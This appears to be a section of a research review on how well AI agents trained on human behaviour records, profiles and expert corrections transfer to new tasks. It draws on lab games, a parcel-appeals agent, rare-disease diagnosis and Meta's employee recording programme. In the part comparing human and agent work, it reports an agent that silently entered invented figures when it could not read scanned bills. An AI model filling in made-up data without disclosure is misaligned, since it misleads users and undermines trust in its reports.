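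The models differed much more on new experiments than on familiar ones. A tenfold increase in size lowered the loss of fine-tuned Qwen models by 0.104 on new experiments, compared with 0.014 on familiar ones. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. A small model fine-tuned on a company's records of its clerks' decisions could therefore predict those decisions very well for ordinary refunds, but do worse on a new type of claim than a larger model that was not trained on the records.

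More records of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. Each time the researchers doubled the number of participants, the largest model improved by less, from 0.016 at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth. Every subset of the data included all 160 experiments. A wider range of tasks might improve transfer more than additional people would, but nobody has tested that yet.

### Which descriptions of people survive a change of rules

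A model can also carry a record into a new setting without fine-tuning, by turning it into a short description of the person. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* by Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a language model wrote these descriptions from records of people's behaviour in earlier experiments. It scored each person from 0 to 10 on features that researchers had taken from the literature and gave evidence for each score, such as a sudden drop in contributions after others gave nothing.

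A second model then used these profiles to simulate new games. The researchers chose the most useful features on one set of experiments, then tested them on different people playing under different rules. They used three families of games:

- In public-goods games, players decide how much to put into a shared fund. The rules vary in such things as group size and whether players can punish each other.
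- In bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. The profiles came from games with two or three types of chip and the test games had four.
- In money-request games, two players each ask for an amount, originally between 11 and 20. They receive it, plus a bonus if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. The test covered 884 new versions of the payoffs.

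The table gives a score for how closely the simulated outcomes matched the distribution of human outcomes. A score of 100 means they matched as closely as a second sample of people would, and 0 means they matched only as closely as a crude reference, such as random play.

| In the prompt | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
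| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All available features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

The features that held up best were closely tied to the decisions in each game. They were how sharply people cut their contributions after others behaved badly in the public-goods game, how much they tended to propose trades of many chips at once in bargaining, and how sensitive they were to the payoffs in the money-request game. Other features that seem just as relevant did harm. In both sets of experiments, describing how readily people made promises about future contributions made the public-goods simulations worse, and describing how readily they accepted profitable offers made the bargaining simulations worse.

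The ranking of features from the earlier experiments largely held under the new rules, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. Adding more features brought no clear benefit. The full profile was clearly worse than the best single feature in bargaining, while the difference in the other two families could be due to chance.

Even a profile with a single feature included extracts from the person's behaviour, so it held more information than the feature alone. Na and colleagues didn't compare the profiles with complete records, which might have done as well or better. The best features also changed when they used different models to write and read the profiles, so a list of features that works for one model may not work for another.

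The money-request result has a more serious limit, because the score pools all the games that share a bonus rule. If people asked for a lot in one version of a game and little in another, and the simulator did the reverse, the pooled distributions would still match perfectly. When the researchers scored each version separately, the simulator did better without a profile than with the best single feature or the full set. The profiles made the overall mix of requests more realistic but didn't help predict how people would respond to a particular change in payoffs.

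Profiles also transferred unevenly between families of games. Profiles from public-goods and bargaining games improved the simulation of money requests, but the best money-request feature lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0. Most people in the money-request study had made only one choice, which may be too little to describe how someone behaves in a group over many rounds.

### Doing the job after the rules change

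An agent that has to succeed at a task should be tested on whether it still succeeds under new rules. Suppose an agent learns from a shop clerk's refund decisions, all made under a 30-day returns limit, and the shop then cuts the limit to 14 days. The agent may have learned to compare the delivery date with the limit, or only that parcels delivered 20 days ago get refunds. Both habits give the right answer under the old limit, but only the first does under the new one.

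*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* cites Chu and colleagues (2025) as finding that reinforcement learning generalises where supervised fine-tuning memorises. This may be because reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use some of its existing behaviours more often. A model that can already compare a date with a limit may keep doing so after reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on someone else's answers can replace that skill with a shortcut.

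Models trained with supervised fine-tuning don't always just memorise their examples. Centaur was trained this way and still improved on new tasks. LeAct's poker student also performed much better with new card ranks when its fine-tuning examples included selected reasons, so the content of the examples can matter as much as the training method.

Reinforcement learning can also teach shortcuts, as it did when a model was trained with complete solutions in its prompt. Rewarding a refund agent for correct decisions wouldn't teach it to read the returns limit if every training case had the same limit. Varying the limit during training is an easy precaution with either method.

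### How well each kind of transfer is supported

The evidence is strongest for transfer to new people doing a familiar task. Centaur achieved this in nearly all of its experiments, and far smaller models can match Centaur. A shop with records from thirty clerks could reasonably expect to predict a thirty-first clerk's decisions on the same kinds of refund, if it also gives the model that clerk's earlier decisions.

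On new versions of a familiar task, Centaur coped with a third option, and a well-chosen feature improved the simulations in all three of Na and colleagues' game families. But the second result concerns the behaviour of whole groups, and the money-request games show that a model can match a group's overall behaviour while wrongly predicting how the group responds to a specific change.

The evidence on new wording is mixed. Centaur handled a new story about the same problem, but its responses changed too little when a small change in wording altered the problem itself. An agent that reads customers' messages will often encounter the second kind of change.

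Support for transfer to unfamiliar tasks and domains is even weaker. Fine-tuning on human choices helped Centaur on average, but most of the smaller fine-tuned models did worse on new experiments than a larger model that had not been fine-tuned. Using a profile from the wrong game did serious harm. Training on recordings of people using Windows and Mac computers did improve the task success of OpenCUA's agents on Linux, so a new setting is not always an obstacle when the tasks are similar.

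Few studies have directly tested transfer from one model to another. Reasons synthesised by one model have helped to train another, but the most useful profile features differed between models.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a model that predicts people's decisions will also act as they would over a whole session. Centaur's developers and critics disagree about one task that was in its training data, and Centaur made far more errors than people on the card-sorting test. Before using such a model to simulate staff or customers, a company should let it run from start to finish on past cases and compare the results with what people did.

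## Evidence from workplaces and deployed systems

Workplaces are a harder test of human records than laboratory games because the cases keep changing and the decisions affect people. Zha and colleagues at the logistics company SF Express report on a major Chinese carrier's agent for handling appeals about who is liable for a damaged parcel. Human auditors approve or reject each appeal and assign it to a category, and the agent learned from recordings of two of them.

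### From recordings to rules

A vision-language model turned 476 of the 555 recordings into usable decision records and also wrote the reasons. A language model then drafted rules about which systems to check, how to judge each kind of appeal, and what the codes in the carrier's software mean.

The first draft of the rules didn't help. Five language models agreed with the auditors on an average of 69.2 per cent of 111 cases with the draft in the prompt, and 70.3 per cent without it. People then used the agent's mistakes to correct the rules over eight rounds, which raised the average to 78.9 per cent.

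But the 111 cases had guided the corrections, and the improvement in approving and rejecting disappeared on 40 new cases, where the models averaged 76.4 per cent with the first draft and 75.1 per cent with the corrected rules. Choosing the right category did improve on the new cases, from 36.4 to 52.2 per cent.

### The rules that one reading missed

The corrections uncovered three pieces of knowledge that Zha and colleagues call trap rules. The most instructive came from a mistaken rule, added in the third round, to reject an appeal if the screen showed a code for shared liability. Two rounds later, the agent got 6 of 20 cases wrong. The screen shows the current code, which a reviewer may have changed while dealing with the appeal. The rule used a result of the decision as a reason for it, much as the driving network did with the brake light.

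The second trap was the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment. It meant that the reviewer was reassigning liability and so accepting the appeal, but this meaning was undocumented. The third was that headquarters sometimes takes a different action from the one the appellant requested, which doesn't count as accepting the appeal.

Experts would probably leave such conventions out of an interview, as the expert tutors left out encouragement. The trap rules are good evidence that a single pass over the records isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the agent learned to judge appeals. The first two rules mostly help it interpret what a reviewer has already done, and would be useless for an appeal that no reviewer had touched.

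Zha and colleagues also stress checking each revision for regressions. In an automated version of the process, a model proposes revisions, and software reruns the previous 15 cases and undoes the changes if accuracy falls by more than 2 percentage points. One case in 15 is 6.7 points, so the software undoes any revision that causes a net loss of even one case.

The evidence for this check is mixed. When an experienced staff member replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without checking it, average accuracy on the 111 cases fell to 66.8 per cent, which a check would have caught. But removing the check from the automated version made no difference to decisions to approve or reject, and improved the choice of category by about 5 points. Fifteen cases may be too few to distinguish a bad revision from chance variation.

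### Twenty-two days in use

For deployment, the team wrote the rules as 1,193 lines of Python and kept revising the code for 22 days in spring 2026. The code never calls a language model. It applies about nine layers of rules in order and approves any appeal the rules don't settle, which is most appeals.

Zha and colleagues say the deployment covered 3,349 resolved cases, but that total combines three test sets, and 2,455 of the cases date from before the 22 days began. Their live testing covered only five parcels, and they call it preliminary. The table shows how often each method agreed with the auditors, including on a separate set of 139 older cases.

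| Method | Cases used to develop the code (993) | Held-out cases (1,462) | A week during deployment (894) | Separate older cases (139) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 74.6% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no rules | 43.8% | | | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected rules in the prompt | 69.8% | | | 77.2% |
| Python code | 79.6% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 74.1% |

On the first set, the code beat the prompted rules by 9.8 percentage points and also beat the language-model system it replaced, which scored 72.7 per cent. However, the team had added rules to the code during the 22 days that weren't in the prompt, so its lead over the prompted rules combines the effect of using code with the effect of the extra work. On the 139 older cases the order reversed, and Opus did best with no rules.

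Much of the code's success comes from approving by default at a carrier where about three-quarters of appeals succeed. On the held-out cases, the code was only 0.7 points better than approving everything, which is within the margin of error. It caught only 29 per cent of the appeals that the auditors rejected. When Opus decided the unsettled appeals instead, agreement fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points because Opus rejected too many.

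Without rules, Opus's decisions matched the auditors' in 43.8 per cent of one set of cases and 82.7 per cent of another, although the auditors approved a similar share of both. The prompts or the case information probably differed, which makes any comparison between the two sets doubtful.

The 139 cases also show that rules can harm a capable model. The first draft of the rules lowered Opus's agreement from 82.7 to 74.1 per cent, but raised agreement from 50.4 to 73.2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, a much weaker model on this task. Zha and colleagues suggest that strong models follow written rules even when they would decide better without them. Still, with the corrected rules Opus caught 90 per cent of the appeals that auditors rejected, compared with 56 per cent without them. A carrier that mainly wants to avoid approving bad appeals might accept the lower overall score.

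Eight rounds of the automated version took two to three hours and cost $5 to $10, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time for the manual version. With the automated version's rules, Opus averaged 80.6 per cent on the 139 cases, slightly better than with the manually corrected rules. The cost excludes the recordings and, more importantly, the auditors' decisions that the process needs to find its mistakes. The carrier gets those decisions free only as long as people keep reviewing every case.

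### What the carrier's results can't show

The auditors saw the agent's recommendation before they decided. If they sometimes deferred to it, the agent would seem more accurate than it was. Zha and colleagues acknowledge this and propose collecting decisions from auditors who haven't seen the advice. The carrier could hide the recommendation for a randomly chosen half of the appeals, which would also show whether the advice saves time or changes decisions. Without random assignment, any change over the 22 days could come from the agent or from differences in the appeals or staff.

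Every score here also measures fidelity to the auditors. To measure task success, the carrier would need a separate check, such as a panel that reopens a sample of appeals.

It is also unclear how much the recordings contributed. The useful corrections came from comparing the agent's decisions with the auditors'. That comparison requires past cases and their outcomes, but not a log of anyone's clicks. Nobody tested a version that began with rules from an interview or a manual. In a small legal test, Zha and colleagues used no recordings and began with handwritten rules about hearsay evidence. Two rounds of correction raised three models' average score from 83.9 to 92.2 per cent, but some of the corrections drew on mistakes in the test cases, so the gain is probably inflated. On four public tasks, the automated version scored an average of only 1.0 point higher than its first draft.

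### Experts who correct the agent's own attempts

Doctors have used a similar process to improve an agent that diagnoses rare diseases, without recording themselves at work. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, began with a written account of how experts approach a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 followed it on 50 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors in the reasoning and proposed a change. A clinician accepted the change only if it was medically sound and didn't worsen results on the 50 cases. After 42 rounds, 17 of which changed the system, the researchers froze the procedure.

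A model therefore produced the actions, while people supplied the starting method and judged the revisions. This resembles DAgger more than behavioural cloning, except that the experts' corrections go into a document that other doctors can read.

On 1,193 new cases, the finished system ranked the right disease first 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 alone. Most of the diseases had not appeared among the 50 development cases. But the system also had access to medical databases, which GPT-5.4 alone did not. The researchers separated the two effects by adding one kind of help at a time. The table shows how often the right disease was ranked first in three public collections of cases, the first of which includes the 50 development cases.

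| Help given to GPT-5.4 | Mixed rare diseases (370) | Poorly catalogued diseases (150) | Broader collection (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Improved prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Improved prompt and databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Full procedure | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

In the broader collection, the databases account for most of the gain and the procedure for only 7.7 points. The procedure mattered far more for poorly catalogued diseases, where it nearly doubled the success rate. This is consistent with an expert's method helping most when the answer is hard to look up. The comparison is better evidence than the carrier's because every version was tested on the same cases and the diagnoses didn't depend on what the agent had advised.

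The benefit was much smaller for patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigation. After the researchers adapted the procedure using 50 of these patients, it raised the success rate among the other 465 from 15.5 to 19.1 per cent, a gain of about 17 patients. Doctors who didn't know which system had produced each answer also scored the full system higher. All these patients had eventually received a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how the system would affect care while doctors are still looking for one.

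In an August 2026 follow-up, *From Answers to Policies*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) try to automate the experts' part. They wrote down how the clinicians investigate a failure, as guidance for an AI investigator. The investigator is instructed to keep several explanations open, predict what each would imply, and run a test that distinguishes them before changing anything. If an agent searches for the wrong document, for example, the investigator first checks whether the right clue was in the agent's input. If it was, supplying more background won't help.

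With this guidance, the investigator wrote instructions that raised another model's score on a set of hard reasoning puzzles from 25.4 to 42.4 per cent. When the researchers replaced the guidance with two generic sentences, the investigator tried two changes, neither of which helped, and gave up after 102 of its 600 permitted attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts' method matters.

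But the detailed guidance also included instructions to be persistent and to aim for a quick gain of about 10 points, whereas the generic version gave the investigator the option to propose a change or stop. This encouragement may account for some of the difference. A fairer comparison would keep the encouragement and remove only the experts' method.

The same paper compares the doctors' earlier diagnostic procedure with GEPA and ACE, two automatic prompt-writing methods that learned from the same 50 cases. On those cases, the procedure scored 66 per cent, GEPA 62 and ACE 68, so a company that looked only at these results would have picked ACE. On the 1,193 new cases, the procedure scored 57.5 per cent, GEPA 42.3 and ACE 40.8. GEPA and ACE had both stored answers to particular cases. The systems also had different tools, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the experts.

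### Where people and agents work differently

Even a perfect record of an expert's steps may be a poor guide for an agent that works differently. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 recordings of people with 64 of agents on the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The people were freelance professionals, three for each task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, a coding agent.

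A model divided each recording into steps. At a high level, 83 per cent of the steps matched between people and agents, nearly always in the same order. But people mostly used spreadsheets, slide editors and other visual tools, while the agents wrote programs for almost everything, including designing logos. At a finer level, the agents' steps matched 34.9 per cent of the human steps that involved programming and only 7.1 per cent of those that didn't.

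On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were between 32.5 and 49.5 percentage points lower. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it entered made-up but plausible figures in a spreadsheet without saying so. These were 2025 agents, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The agents' preference for writing programs seems more likely to last, because it is often faster.

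Wang and colleagues also gave agents a written outline of how a person had done the task. With the outline, the agent that had invented the figures opened the bills one at a time, read each, and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. In another task, the outline didn't help an agent that couldn't find its way through the folders, because the agent apparently knew what to do but couldn't do it. It succeeded once a person had collected the files. These are two demonstrations rather than an experiment, but they suggest that a human record helps when the agent has chosen a bad method and not when it lacks a skill.

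If the goal is task success, it makes more sense for an agent to copy the order in which people work and the checks they make than their clicks. The better freelancers often stopped to verify a result before going on, which an agent can do in its own way. They also kept rereading the instructions, perhaps because people forget them, but an agent with the instructions in its prompt may gain nothing from rereading. If the goal is to simulate office workers, the agent needs to copy the clicks and the rereading too.

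Recordings of people at work may also include work done by AI, in which case an agent trained on them would learn partly from other models. About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who didn't use it, and those who handed over the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower. The freelancers chose whether and how to use AI, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap in speed.

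### Recording a workforce at Meta

In April 2026, Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme to record US employees' clicks, keystrokes and screens for training AI. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, quotes the company's explanation that agents that help with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them. Meta said it would not use the data for anything else. According to the announcement, its models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from a drop-down menu.

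Staff could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). They objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. In early June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask to be excluded permanently, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request.

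Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused the programme. It was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not disclosed how it used the data or whether any model had trained on it.

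The carrier's recordings raised fewer of these problems. They covered two auditors who had agreed to take part, and the software masked passwords, ignored listed websites and stored the data locally. But one person's consent doesn't cover everyone else who appears in the record. An employee at Meta could pause the software before opening a private chat, but the colleague they were chatting with had no control over the recording.

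Privacy protections also limit what an agent can learn. If people pause the recording whenever they handle salary or medical leave files, the record will contain few examples of how a careful person handles them. A company may well accept that loss, but it shouldn't assume that an agent trained on the remaining recordings can handle those files.

A log like Meta's is an action-only trace. It may be enough to teach an agent to use a drop-down menu, but it leaves out employees' reasons and whether their decisions turned out to be right. Training on recorded computer use has helped some weaker agents. Meta evidently expected its own recordings to be useful, but it has not reported that training on them improved an agent.
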